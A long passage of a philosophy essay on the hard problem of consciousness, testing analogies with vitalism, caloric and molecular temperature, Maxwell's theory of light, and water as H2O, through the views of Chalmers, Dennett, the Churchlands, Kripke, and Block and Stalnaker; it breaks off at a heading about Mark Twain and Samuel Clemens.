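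He also doubts that the subtraction proves much, and uses an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If we take away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth mentioning remains, but colours also have brightness and saturation, so colour is not just hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without functions and still be more than them. This seems right, so Dennett has to show that experience is nothing but functions, which is a stronger claim than that it cannot exist without them.

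Chalmers adds that most people in informal surveys say that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, Dennett's university. The experiments by Sytsma and Machery and by Díaz give some reason to doubt that people without philosophical training would agree.

### Did vitalists ever ask for more?

Chalmers also replies that, historically, vitalists asked how a mere physical system could perform such complicated functions, never why those functions come with life. In his view, Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because a real one would have been satisfied once biologists had found the mechanisms.

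Driesch fits this description well. He argued that no machine could make a whole larva from half an embryo, so an account of how cells do it would have refuted him. LaPorte makes the same point about Bichat and Liebig, who proposed vital forces that biologists looked for and did not find. He argues that these were empirical questions about which mechanisms exist, and nobody doubted that finding more mechanisms could answer them.

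LaPorte is replying mainly to John Searle, who rejects Dennett's view of consciousness but thinks that vitalism is an encouraging precedent. Searle says that life stopped seeming mysterious once biologists had a much richer account of its mechanisms, and that the same should happen with consciousness. LaPorte points out that some vitalists, such as L. R. Wheeler in a 1939 book, argued for vitalism by appealing to consciousness itself. Biologists have not answered that argument by explaining metabolism. This part of vitalism is the mind-body problem itself, so it is no precedent for solving that problem.

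He also tries to show that life and experience differ in principle. If a stomach contained the right chemicals in the right conditions and did not digest food, chemists would have to revise their laws. But if doctors found a wounded soldier in whom the nerve activity that usually accompanies pain accompanied the taste of beer instead, they would give up a correlation between that activity and pain, and the laws of chemistry would be unaffected.

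The soldier is a weak example because his brain is damaged, and a damaged stomach may also fail to digest food without any change in the laws of chemistry. To make the contrast, LaPorte needs two physically identical people who feel different things, which brings back the dispute over zombies.

The philosopher Brian Garrett (2006) argues in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* that the analogy has merit and that people should be sceptical of Chalmers's argument for dismissing it. The historical question is whether any vitalist actually thought that life was something more than the functions of living things.

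Nehemiah Grew, an English botanist who died in 1712, may have been a vitalist. According to Garrett (2003), in *Vitalism and teleology in the natural philosophy of Nehemiah Grew*, he rejected the idea that life is a property added to matter. He thought that life is not bodily, and that the atoms making up a body are not themselves alive. Grew argued in his *Cosmologia Sacra* (1701) that arranging parts, however skilfully, cannot produce life. The parts of a watch are no more alive when assembled than when they lie in a heap. Adding nerves to an ear, and a brain to the nerves, only adds one body to another.

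Grew seems to have thought that no arrangement of parts was the right sort of thing to amount to life. He did not say that some particular function was too difficult for matter. His view sounds a lot like that of Dennett's vitalist, and it counts against Chalmers's claim that there never was a hard problem of life.

But Grew's example is an ear, and he wanted to know how it could hear. If he meant that a bodily organ can react to sounds but cannot be aware of them, he was worried about experience, and Chalmers can say that he was right to worry. Grew lived before philosophers clearly separated life from sensation, so it is hard to tell whether he thought that plants, as well as people, had something extra. If he did, he is a precedent for an intelligent person being convinced that physical explanation leaves something out when it does not. This is a reason for Chalmers to be less confident,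 but it is only a weak argument that he is wrong, since people have also been right that an explanation left something out.

A different reply to Chalmers is that his idea of experience is just as theoretical as the idea of a vital spirit. *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* defends this reply using hylomorphism, the view, going back to Aristotle, that a thing's structure is as basic as its matter. On this view, a human being is matter with a structure that keeps it together, and seeing a tomato is coordinating one's eyes, brain and movements with it in a certain way. A description of all the parts, their powers and how they are coordinated therefore accounts for everything about the experience, including how it feels. The description might not help a blind person imagine seeing, but communicating an experience is different from accounting for it. So the hard problem arises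 only for people who have already rejected hylomorphism.

This shows at most that hylomorphism and the hard problem cannot both be right. A person can wonder why her tooth hurts without holding any theory about structure, and a critic will say that describing the coordination is just describing more functions.

### Rovelli on the record of science

The comparison with life is still popular. In the 2026 essay *There Is No 'Hard Problem Of Consciousness'*, the theoretical physicist Rovelli includes it among several apparent gaps that turned out not to exist. People once found it hard to accept that the heavens and the earth are of the same nature, then that humans and other animals are cousins, and then that living things are of the same nature as inanimate matter. He expects the gap between soul and body to disappear too, and urges people to give up the dualism that he thinks the debate on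 consciousness has introduced.

Rovelli thinks that understanding the brain will not make the soul unreal, just as learning that the earth turns did not make sunsets unreal. On his view, "red" is the name of a process that people undergo when they see or remember red things. This process naturally seems different to the person whose brain it happens in than to a scientist observing it. He says that we no more need to explain why red looks red than why a cat looks like a cat.

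The record he describes is some evidence for physicalism, particularly for someone with no other view about experience. It is weaker evidence if Chalmers is right about how experience differs from the other cases, because biologists closed the gap between living and inanimate matter by explaining functions. Rovelli objects that nobody can know now what people would understand if they understood the brain. But Chalmers's argument is about what any physical account could explain, including future ones.

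Rovelli's remark about cats doesn't help either, because there is plenty to explain about why cats look as they do, and biologists can explain it by describing their genes, their fur and the light it reflects. Rovelli also traces belief in the hard problem to people's fear of belonging with inanimate matter. He may be right about some people, but their arguments could still be good.

### Viruses, crabs and machines

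If the comparison with life holds, it has a consequence for which creatures matter morally. A virus has only some of the usual features of living things. It has genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and can reproduce only inside a cell. Biologists who know all this may still disagree about whether viruses are alive. No experiment would settle the disagreement, because there is no vital force to detect and the only remaining question is how to use the word "alive".

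It is unclear whether viruses are alive because life involves several features and we have no rule about which ones count. This differs from being unsure whether a man with thin hair is bald, where there is one scale with no exact cut-off.

If "conscious" is like "alive", there could be animals and machines with no hidden fact about whether they are conscious. Suppose a crab guards its wounds, learns to avoid places where it got hurt, and leaves a good shelter to escape a shock, but cannot dread an injury or remember one as a person does. On this view, once zoologists have found out which of these things the crab does and how, they have nothing left to discover about whether it is conscious. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, accepts this conclusion and says that whether a physical process counts as conscious is a matter of definition.

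Most people who worry about animals assume that whether a crab feels pain is a fact somebody could discover with the right test, like whether a ring is gold. If there is no such fact, people have to decide which of the crab's abilities and reactions they care about. A test for whether a machine is really conscious would then be as misguided as a test for whether a virus is really alive, although engineers could still test whether the machine keeps track of its own states and tries to avoid some of them.

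People who accept this view say it doesn't require anyone to care less about animals, since people came to treat animals better without a theory of experience. Some also conclude that engineers should not build machines whose status is unclear in this way, at least until there is more agreement about what matters. Schwitzgebel has proposed a similar policy for a different reason. He thinks we may not know which theory of consciousness is right, and that it would be a grave mistake to treat a conscious machine as a tool or to make sacrifices for a machine that feels nothing.

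The cases may turn out to be less arbitrary than this suggests. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that living things must store hereditary information in a stable molecule with no simple repeating pattern, and DNA turned out to be such a molecule. So biologists found something important that nearly all living things share, though it does not settle whether viruses are alive. Neuroscientists might find something similar about whatever makes people say they are conscious.

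The main objection is that experience does not seem to allow for borderline cases like the virus. It seems that either there is something it is like to be a crab, however faint, or there is nothing. A person falling asleep may have dimmer and dimmer experiences, but a very dim experience is still an experience. When someone drops a crab into boiling water, it is hard to believe that whether it hurts depends on how people choose to use the word "hurt", since their choice makes no difference to the crab.

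An illusionist can reply that this conviction is part of the illusion, and that Grew was presumably just as sure that a thing either has life in it or does not. That may be true, but the illusionist needs the arguments for illusionism to show it. The comparison with life isn't enough, because the two sides disagree about whether experience is like life in this respect.

However, people who think that experience is real and physical may reach the same conclusion by another route. Papineau, a type-B physicalist, has argued that the concept of experience is vague when people apply it to creatures very different from themselves. If human pain is a physical state, an octopus may be in a state with a similar function but a different physical makeup, and the way people use the concept of pain may not determine whether that state counts as pain. On his view, human pain is real even though there may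 be no answer about the octopus.

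## Light and heat: what happens to the way things feel

Physicists concluded that caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought heat consisted of, does not exist. They kept the concept of temperature and found that in a gas it amounts to the energy of moving molecules. Neither result explained why a fire feels warm. Critics of reductionism think this omission is the most important fact about the case, while reductionists think it only shows that a theory of heat is not also a theory of the brain.

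### Caloric

Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid whose particles repel each other and cling to ordinary matter. Heating an object adds caloric, which pushes the object's parts further apart, so most things expand when they get hot. When someone mixes hot water with cold, the cold water gains as much heat as the hot water loses, as expected if heat is a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the theory to show that the most work an ideal engine can get from a quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures it runs between, a result physicists still accept.

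Friction was harder to explain. In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon in Munich, reported an experiment in which horses turned a blunt borer against a brass cylinder surrounded by water. After two and a half hours the water boiled. Believers in caloric said the borer was squeezing it out of the brass. But the heat showed no sign of running out, and Rumford found that the metal chips gave as much heat to cold water as an equal weight of solid metal, so they did not seem to have lost any caloric.

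Many physicists went on believing that heat was a fluid for another forty years. Then James Joule used falling weights to turn a paddle in a tank of water, and measured how much the water warmed. By his figures, 772 pounds falling one foot will warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He got nearly the same rate when he stirred mercury or rubbed iron plates together. Other physicists showed that an engine uses up some of the heat that passes through it. If work can turn into heat and heat into work, the total amount of heat isn't fixed, as it would be if heat were a conserved fluid.

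### Temperature in a gas

The successful theory treats a gas as a swarm of molecules. Suppose N molecules, each of mass m, fly about in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that approaches one wall at speed u bounces back at the same speed, which changes its momentum by 2mu. It has to travel 2L before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/u, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mu²/L. We can add up these forces for all the molecules and divide by the wall's area, L², to get the pressure p. This gives p = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where V is the volume of the box and the angle brackets mean the average over all the molecules. The molecules have no preferred direction, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², the square of a molecule's full speed. Hence:

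pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩

Experimenters had already found, by measuring thin gases, that pressure multiplied by volume rises in proportion to temperature. In modern notation:

pV = NkT

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, counted up from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Both right-hand sides equal pV, so they equal each other, and (1/3)m⟨v²⟩ = kT. Multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives:

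(1/2)m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

The left-hand side is the average energy a molecule has because it is moving from place to place. At 300 kelvins, a warm summer's day, this is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy moves at roughly 520 metres per second, faster than sound. A hydrogen molecule has the same average energy at that temperature, but it is much lighter and moves at about 1,900 metres per second.

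### Ernest Nagel's bridge laws

Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel) used this case as a main example in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his model, scientists reduce one theory to another by deducing the old theory's laws from the new one. The kinetic theory of gases is about masses and speeds and does not contain the word "temperature", so deducing a law about temperature from it requires an extra premise that connects the two vocabularies. Philosophers now call such premises bridge laws. Here the bridge law is that the mean kinetic energy equals (3/2)kT. Substituting this into the molecular law gives pV = NkT.

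The bridge law gets independent support from its other predictions. For example, if the law is right, warming a mole of argon (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) by one kelvin at a fixed volume should take about 12.5 joules, and it does. Without such support the argument would look circular, because the derivation above assumed both gas laws in order to find the bridge law.

Ernest Nagel allowed that a bridge law could be a convention or a factual hypothesis. If the law is only a factual correlation, it leaves open Carruthers's possibility that a separate property accompanies the motion and physicists ignore it for the sake of simplicity.

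Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, also treats reduction as a relation between theories, in which scientists map the old theory's terms onto the new one's. She and her husband Paul think that the fit comes in degrees. Churchland and Churchland's *Intertheoretic Reduction* places Kepler's laws of planetary motion near one end of a spectrum, since Newton could deduce them from his theory by assuming that planets are tiny compared with the sun. Newton's laws fit Einstein's theory less well, because Einstein's theory, unlike Newton's, makes a body's length depend on the frame of reference. Phlogiston and caloric are at the far end, because scientists found nothing in the new theories similar enough to either one to keep it.

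They also point out that temperature is strictly identical to mean kinetic energy only in gases. In a solid, the particles oscillate, and their energy keeps switching between kinetic and potential. In a very hot plasma, there are no molecules left. A vacuum contains no matter, and its temperature depends on how the energy of the radiation passing through it is distributed across wavelengths. Physicists call all of these temperatures because they interact and obey the same laws of equilibrium. So "temperature" is rather like "gene", a word for a role that different things can fill.

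Ernest Nagel thought that reducing something does not abolish it. If physiologists discovered all the conditions under which headaches occur, he said, headaches would not turn out to be illusory. He seems right, but headaches are a harder case than temperature. Physicists could check the bridge law linking temperature to molecular energy because temperature already occurred in laws about pressure, volume and the flow of heat, and molecular energy fit those laws. A headache also has a role, since it makes people lie down and take aspirin, and neuroscientists could check whether some brain process fills that role. But Thomas Nagel objected that the feel of the headache might not be part of the role.

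### Where the warmth went

The gas laws do not describe how a hot gas feels, and physicists had good reasons to leave the feeling out. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same room temperature because the metal draws heat out of the hand faster. John Locke observed in the seventeenth century that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, and concluded that warmth as people feel it is not in the water. Newton took a similar view of colour. *Philosophy and Color* quotes his remark in the *Opticks* that the rays are not coloured and only have a power "to stir up a sensation of this or that color". A suitable mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light of about 580 nanometres, so even people with perfect eyesight cannot tell from a colour what wavelengths are reaching them.

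Thomas Nagel noticed that this separation helped the reductions to succeed. When physicists discovered that sound is a wave in air or some other medium, they left out what it is like to hear a sound, which "remains unreduced". He thought this was unavoidable, because if people and members of a very different species can both understand the same wave, their shared understanding cannot include how it sounds to either of them. His eyeless Martian could understand lightning for the same reason. People first get the idea of lightning from seeing a flash, but they use it to think about something beyond how the flash looks.

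An experience is a harder case. Someone who wants to understand the discharge can treat the dazzle as its effect on observers. But if she wants to understand the dazzle itself, she can't treat it as an effect on some further observer, because there isn't one.

Physicists redefined heat as molecular motion and treated the sensation of heat as one of its effects. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that people could reduce pain in exactly the same way, by defining "pain" as whatever nerve activity causes sensations of pain. But the sensation would still be left over, and it is the part people care about when they want pain explained.

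Searle thought consciousness was "just an ordinary biological feature of the world", caused by the brain, as Stapp quotes him in *The Hard Problem*. He thought the failure to reduce it followed from the way people make definitions and had few consequences for science. Stapp, a physicist, argues instead that classical mechanics deals with things that exist whether or not anyone experiences them, so no arrangement of those things could yield experience, and he looks to quantum mechanics. His premise doesn't establish that conclusion, since money is also absent from Newton's mechanics and nobody thinks banks need a new physics.

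### The economy of Peru

Paul Churchland answered Searle in the London Review of Books in 1994. He granted that the theory of heat explains almost nothing about the feeling of warmth, but pointed out that it also explains nothing about the effects of heat on Peru's national product or on the cholesterol in bluebirds' eggs. Explaining those effects also requires a theory of economies or of birds, just as explaining the feeling of warmth also requires a theory of the brain, which scientists had only recently begun to construct.

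This is a good answer to anyone who argues that warmth cannot be physical because the physics of heat left it out. But it doesn't show that warmth is like Peru's national product. An economist who had traced the effects of a hot year on harvests, fishing and factory hours would have nothing left to explain about the national product, because it is just the value of what people produce. The question is whether a neuroscientist could explain warmth as completely. A reader, William Dowling, wrote in to say that physics can account for a cold glass of water on a hot day, but that his consciousness of it remained to be explained. This is fair as a comment on physics, but Churchland had not claimed that physics alone would explain consciousness.

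Scientists have also studied the feeling of warmth itself. In 1997 physiologists found that capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, opens a channel in certain nerve endings that also opens at temperatures above about 43 degrees Celsius. This explains why a chilli and a scalding drink feel alike. Churchland and Churchland give similar examples for other senses. One theory represents each taste by the activity of four types of receptor on the tongue, and so explains which tastes resemble each other. A theory of colour vision with three dimensions predicts the main forms of colour blindness, in which one dimension is missing. These theories explain how sensations are related, but critics will say they leave out why any of them feels like something. Still, the relations were part of what people wanted explained, so science can explain at least some of how things feel.

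In his review, Churchland also attacks the argument that mental states cannot be brain states because people know their mental states in a special way, by introspection. He compares this to an argument about aspirin. John knows that aspirin relieves pain but not that acetylsalicylic acid does, yet aspirin is acetylsalicylic acid. Searle had said that he meant a difference in how pains exist, not in how people know about them. Churchland replied that this assumes what Searle had to prove. He seems right that no reductionist has to accept Searle's premise that first-person features are different from third-person features. But the aspirin example shows only that pains *could* be brain states even though people know them differently.

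Churchland's favourite example comes from a cookbook. *Betty Crocker's Microwave Cooking* explained that microwaves make the water molecules in food vibrate, producing friction, which creates heat. This is a mistake, because the motion of the molecules already is the heat. Churchland thinks that Searle makes the same mistake when he says that the brain causes consciousness, as though consciousness were something more than brain activity. In the scientific examples Churchland knows of, when small-scale events cause a large-scale property, the property also consists of small-scale events. For example, compressing a gas raises its temperature, and the temperature is the energy of the molecules.

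This is awkward for Searle, who wants consciousness to be an ordinary biological feature and also irreducible. It is less awkward for a dualist, who openly accepts something further. Also, we only know that the cookbook is wrong because physicists matched temperature with molecular energy in such detail. Neuroscientists have not yet done the same for pain.

### Gases that do not get hot

In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) borrows an example from Francis Crick, in which someone imagines a world where gases do not get hot even though their molecules move at great speed. Being able to imagine this is no argument against identifying temperature with molecular energy. She thinks that imagining zombies is no better as an argument about consciousness, because it shows only that someone can imagine them.

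Someone who imagines a fast-moving gas with a low temperature has overlooked something, because its molecules would hit the walls hard, push up the mercury in a thermometer and set fire to paper. Anyone who works through the derivation can see this. He can easily imagine that the gas does not *feel* hot to anyone, but then he has imagined something about people, not about gases. Saul Kripke relied on a similar distinction to contrast heat with pain. So far, no calculation would show a believer in zombies what he has overlooked, though a reductionist could fairly answer that there was none for heat before the nineteenth century.

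Her main charge is that her opponents argue from ignorance. They notice that scientists do not understand consciousness, and conclude that scientists never will, or that the explanation must be very strange. She compares them to someone who hears a rapping noise in the woods at night and decides it must be otherworldly, though it could be a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin. Adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not strengthen the argument, since this only describes the limits of the speaker's imagination.

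She also gives examples of how badly people judge which problems are hard. Astronomers thought a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would disappear as more data came in, but it took Einstein's revolution in physics to explain it. Many people thought we could never find out what the stars are made of, because nobody could fetch a sample. Then chemists discovered that each element gives off its own pattern of colours when heated, which let astronomers identify the elements in stars from their light. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to understand how proteins fold before they could understand heredity. They solved heredity first, and protein folding was still unsolved when she wrote.

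These stories are good evidence against anyone who relies on a feeling that consciousness is especially mysterious. Chalmers also relies on an argument about structure and function. It could be wrong, but it is a claim about what kind of thing a physical account is, and it does not depend on how much neuroscientists knew in 1996. The stories are not direct counterexamples to it, because the orbit of Mercury, the composition of stars and the copying of genes are all matters of structure and function. Her better objection is that he assumes an answer to a question researchers are still studying. People often don't notice things until their attention shifts to them, so attention may be a crucial element of consciousness. She thinks his definition rules this out. It doesn't quite, since he allows that consciousness might depend on attention and asks why it does, but he has ruled out in advance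 that any result about attention could be the whole answer.

She also raises a less discussed doubt about the line between explaining functions and explaining experience. Everyone agrees that a brick falling on a bare foot hurts and that a clear sky looks blue, but philosophers disagree about whether it feels like anything to know where one's arm is without looking. She thinks it does, while Elizabeth Anscombe denied that people need any such feeling in order to know. If people cannot agree on which states are felt, the line is less clear than examples like pain suggest.

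### The philosopher who denied that light was electromagnetic

James Clerk Maxwell proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In *The Rediscovery of Light* (1996), Paul Churchland imagines a philosopher who rejects this using light-based versions of ten arguments that consciousness is not physical.

The philosopher grants that physicists can explain how light bends and reflects, but says they have left out its visibility, which one can appreciate only from the visual point of view. In his version of Jackson's Mary argument, Mary is blind and knows everything about electromagnetic waves. He says she would learn something about light if she gained her sight, so light is more than electromagnetic waves. He also says he can conceive of a universe full of electromagnetic waves in which everything is dark.

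Everyone now thinks his conclusion is false, so Churchland suspects that the original arguments are faulty too. He thinks they appeal most to people who know little about the relevant science. He and Patricia Churchland had told a similar story in 1990, about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that Maxwell was wrong. To produce visible light, he would have to move the magnet back and forth hundreds of trillions of times a second.

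Chalmers replies that any force the parodies have comes from the experience of seeing. Visibility and the visual point of view involve a person who sees, and blind Mary lacks the experience of sight. He can make sense of the dark universe only as one where the same waves travel but nobody has any experience of seeing. So if the physicist has left anything out, it is what seeing is like. Physicists could reasonably postpone that question, but someone who studies experience can't.

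Churchland's philosopher could insist that he means some feature of light unrelated to anyone's experience. Chalmers answers that nobody would then have a reason to believe in it, and this seems right. Such a feature would be like the shadow gene. Chalmers also doubts that many people ever found such arguments about heat or light persuasive. The nearest real example may be Goethe, who attacked Newton's theory of colour in 1810. But his complaint was largely about colour as people see it, including after-images and coloured shadows, which fits Chalmers's diagnosis.

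Even in physics, the definition of light depends partly on the observer. Physicists usually use "light" to mean waves of about 400 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range the human eye can see. Maxwell's equations don't set those limits, and *Scientifically Induced Conceptual Change?* questions whether such divisions mark natural kinds or only make the spectrum easier to discuss. This does little to help Chalmers, though, because an engineer could find the same limits by measuring which wavelengths make the eye respond.

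I think Chalmers has the better argument about the parodies. Blind Mary does learn something that the theory of light leaves out, and the imaginary philosopher's mistake is to think it is a fact about light. The parody therefore gives no reason to think that Jackson's Mary learns nothing, since anything she learns is about experience.

Chalmers adds that observers detect only the structure and function of outside objects, and that consciousness is the one case in which people have access to anything else. A reductionist can still resist this as illusionists do, by denying that people have such access even to their own experiences. But to show that they lack it, he needs an argument about introspection, which examples from optics do not supply.

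Paul Churchland thought the answer would depend on whether neuroscientists find "suitably systematic neural analogues" for all the properties of mental states. Suppose they found nerve activity that varied with felt warmth in every way people can report, growing stronger as the warmth did and shading into the activity for burning as warmth shades into a burn. That match would be as detailed as the one physicists found for temperature. Churchland would then identify warmth with the nerve activity, and Chalmers would ask the same question he asked about Crick and Koch's rhythms.

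## Water and H2O: whether identities need explaining

Paul Churchland would identify the feeling of warmth with nerve activity if the two matched closely enough. Philosophers who defend such identifications often compare them with chemists' discovery that water is H2O. Nobody now asks why H2O should be water, so if pain is a kind of nerve activity in the same sense, perhaps nobody needs to ask why that activity hurts. The usual example of such activity is the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry slow, burning pain, although nobody thinks pain is really that simple.

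### Known by observation, but could not have been false

The first modern identity theorists, such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s, thought "pain is C-fibre stimulation" was no more problematic than "water is H2O". According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), they took both to be contingent, meaning true but possibly false had things been different. This seemed natural because people discover such things by observation and can easily imagine the experiments turning out differently.

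In the early 1970s Saul Kripke argued that how people find out a truth and whether it could have been false are separate questions. For example, someone may learn that a certain large number is prime by observing a computer's output, but the number could not have failed to be prime.

Kripke's argument is simplest for names. Ancient astronomers called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and both turned out to be Venus. Mars could have been the bright planet in the evening sky, but then Mars would have taken Hesperus's place, and Hesperus would still have been Venus. Since both names refer to one planet, and a planet can't be distinct from itself, Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. Still, nobody could have known this without looking at the sky.

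Kripke thought "water" works in much the same way. People use it for the particular stuff in their rivers, whatever its chemistry turns out to be. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Many philosophers say that Twin Earth has no water, only something easily mistaken for it. If so, water could not have been XYZ. People who think they are imagining water that isn't H2O are imagining some other liquid in the rivers, which is possible, and wrongly calling it water. Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) also applies Kripke's view to "heat is the motion of molecules", which is necessarily true if it is true.

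The argument depends on how people use the word "water". Someone who used it for any clear, drinkable liquid found in rivers would count XYZ as a kind of water. McDowell points out in *Externalism without Essentialism* that Putnam himself came to reject some of Kripke's commitments. But if Kripke is right about even a few such words, type-B physicalists have a useful precedent. They can say that pain without C-fibre firing, or a zombie, is like water without H2O, which was never possible, although people could not rule it out before they discovered what water is made of. Kripke was not a physicalist, and he thought pain was a different case.

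### Working out that water is H2O

Since people need observation to know that water is H2O, we can ask how much of the work observation does and how much comes from understanding the word "water". Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that someone who had all the underlying facts would need only the concept of water to work out the rest. Simplified, the reasoning goes like this:

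1. H2O is the stuff around here that fills the rivers and lakes, falls as rain, is clear and drinkable, and so on.
2. If some stuff around here does all that, it is water.
3. So water is H2O.

Chemists had to discover the first step, but Chalmers and Jackson think anyone with the concept of water can know the second without further observation. So "water is H2O" is a posteriori, while "if those are the facts, then water is H2O" is a priori.

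They add three things to the physical facts. The first is something like a "you are here" mark on a map, because a complete physical description of the universe would cover both Earth and Twin Earth, if there were such a planet, and the reader needs to know which one she is on. The second is a statement that nothing else exists, because a list of physical facts doesn't by itself rule out angels. The third is the facts about people's experiences, because recognising water or heat depends partly on how things look and feel.

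Chalmers and Jackson hold that having a concept is being able to tell what falls under it when one has enough information. They do not claim that anyone can define water, and they compare it with knowledge, using a case from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. Most readers judge that Smith doesn't know what he inferred, even though it is true and he has good reasons to believe it. They can judge this without a definition of knowledge, which philosophers have tried for decades to find and failed.

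This is compatible with Kripke's view that, given how things actually are, water could not have been XYZ. If explorers reported that the liquid in all our rivers was XYZ, and we believed them, we would conclude that water is XYZ. We already know this about our concept of water.

There seems to be no similar second step for pain, unless type-A physicalists are right that being in pain is just being in a state with certain causes and effects. Chalmers and Jackson take no side on that here. They agreed about what a reductionist has to show, but Jackson, who had become a physicalist by then, thought it could be shown, and Chalmers did not.

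### Is the concept of water enough?

Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, objects to the second step. He says it sounds like a truism because "does all that" abbreviates an enormous description in the language of physics, in which the word "water" never appears. A clever enough reader might judge from the description that the stuff was water, but she need not be relying on her concept alone, because people learn a lot about the world while learning words. A customer who asks what a pixel is may learn in the same conversation which of two monitors is better, but that fact is not part of the concept of a pixel. Similarly, a judgement about H2O might draw on what the reader has learned about chemistry. If so, nobody has shown that the identity follows from the facts plus the concept.

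Chalmers and Jackson answer a related worry, that readers judge H2O to be water partly because they believe the world is fairly simple. They reply that readers can also say what would count as water if a description of a very complicated world were true. The belief in simplicity would then be false, so it can't justify their judgement. At most it helps to explain how they came to have the concept. This is a good reply about any particular background belief, but Polger can still appeal to Timothy Williamson's suggestion that people have a general skill, which is neither a belief nor part of any concept, at thinking about what would happen if things were different.

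Polger concludes that water and experience may be in the same position, since neither follows from physics by concepts alone. I think he is right that nobody has ruled this out for water, but it helps the reductionist less than he hopes. Whatever ability people use to identify water, it would take a well-informed reader securely from the physical facts to "that is water". A physical description of a man who has just hit his thumb would lead her to guess that he is in pain, but she would be relying on her own case, and the description would not let her rule out that he is a zombie.

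A reductionist might predict that people who grow up with neuroscience will one day see pain in descriptions of the brain as easily as we see water in descriptions of H2O. Chalmers replies to a similar suggestion that if these people have learned to use "pain" as a word for a certain brain process, they have built the identity into their concept, and using that concept to derive the identity would be cheating.

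### Accepting an identity because it is simpler

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, Block and Stalnaker (1999) deny that even an ideal reasoner could deduce truths about water from the physical facts. They imagine a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules and who is given a complete physical theory and a particle-level description of water boiling. She can't deduce that the process described is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on a planet like Twin Earth, where boiling is a different process. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only information about her own location in the world.

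Another example is ghost heat, an imaginary nonphysical thing that exists alongside molecular motion and has exactly the same effects. If ghost heat existed, there would arguably be two kinds of heat, and "heat is molecular motion" would be false. But the facts of physics would be the same with or without ghost heat, so they don't imply that heat is molecular motion. Block and Stalnaker say that we reject ghost heat because the world is simpler without it. Chalmers and Jackson roughly agree, but say that simplicity helps us find out what the facts are, including that there is nothing else. Once we have those facts, the concept of heat is enough to conclude that heat is molecular motion.

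Both sides think that scientists rely on simplicity. They disagree about whether scientists need it only before they ask which stuff is water, or also to answer that question.

Block uses the freezing of water to illustrate what an identity adds to an explanation. Physicists can explain why H2O molecules lock into a lattice when their average energy falls. To explain why cooling water makes it freeze, we have to add that water is H2O, that temperature is average molecular energy, and that freezing is the formation of a lattice. Someone who accepted only that these things always go together would have three unexplained correlations. Block thinks we should accept the identities because they give us explanations we would not otherwise have and don't raise new puzzles.

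The same reasoning could apply to experience. Suppose neuroscientists found a brain process that occurred whenever a person was in pain and at no other time. If pain is that process, there is no further question of why the two occur together, whereas a dualist needs an extra law to connect them. On this view, the reductionist can accept that no functional definition captures pain and still conclude that pain is physical.

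### Light and the speed of electromagnetic waves

Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, objects that scientists don't conclude that two things are identical just because they always occur together. Roughly speaking, an animal has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but nobody thinks that having a heart is the same as having a circulatory system. Jaegwon Kim (2005) made the related objection that scientists explain a correlation by finding one underlying process or a common cause, and don't generally identify the two things.

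Defenders of identity often cite Maxwell's theory of light in reply. Maxwell calculated that an electromagnetic disturbance should travel at about 311 million metres per second. Two recent measurements of the speed of light had given 315 million and 298 million, and he concluded that light is itself an electromagnetic disturbance. Eronen accepts that this was an identification and that it explained why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, but it did not explain why they occur in the same places. It also remained a hypothesis until it passed further tests, such as Heinrich Hertz's demonstration in the 1880s that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

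Eronen finds the same pattern in research on the eye. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick reported rare cells in the retinas of cats that respond sluggishly to light, and more strongly the brighter it is. Much later, researchers found rare cells in mammals' retinas that contain a light-sensitive pigment called melanopsin and respond in the same way. The two are very probably the same cells, but when Eronen wrote, nobody had checked that they share all their other properties. He argues that the claim that every kind of experience is a kind of physical state differs from scientific identities like this one, because its defenders propose it to explain why experiences and brain states occur together, and because no experiment could distinguish it from dualism.

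He is right that occurring together is not enough, but a reductionist need not rely on that alone. The match Churchland hoped for would cover many properties, and identifying the feeling with the nerve activity would explain those shared properties, much as Maxwell's identification of light with electromagnetic waves explained their shared speed.

The objection about testing also applies to Maxwell's claim that light is an electromagnetic wave. Hertz could not have refuted someone who held that light merely accompanies electromagnetic waves, as the shadow gene accompanies DNA. So simplicity has a role even in Eronen's best example.

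An appeal to simplicity is also easier to defend for identity claims than for eliminativism, because a philosopher who identifies pain with nerve activity still believes in pain. She rejects only the idea that pain is something more than that activity.

### Why is Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?

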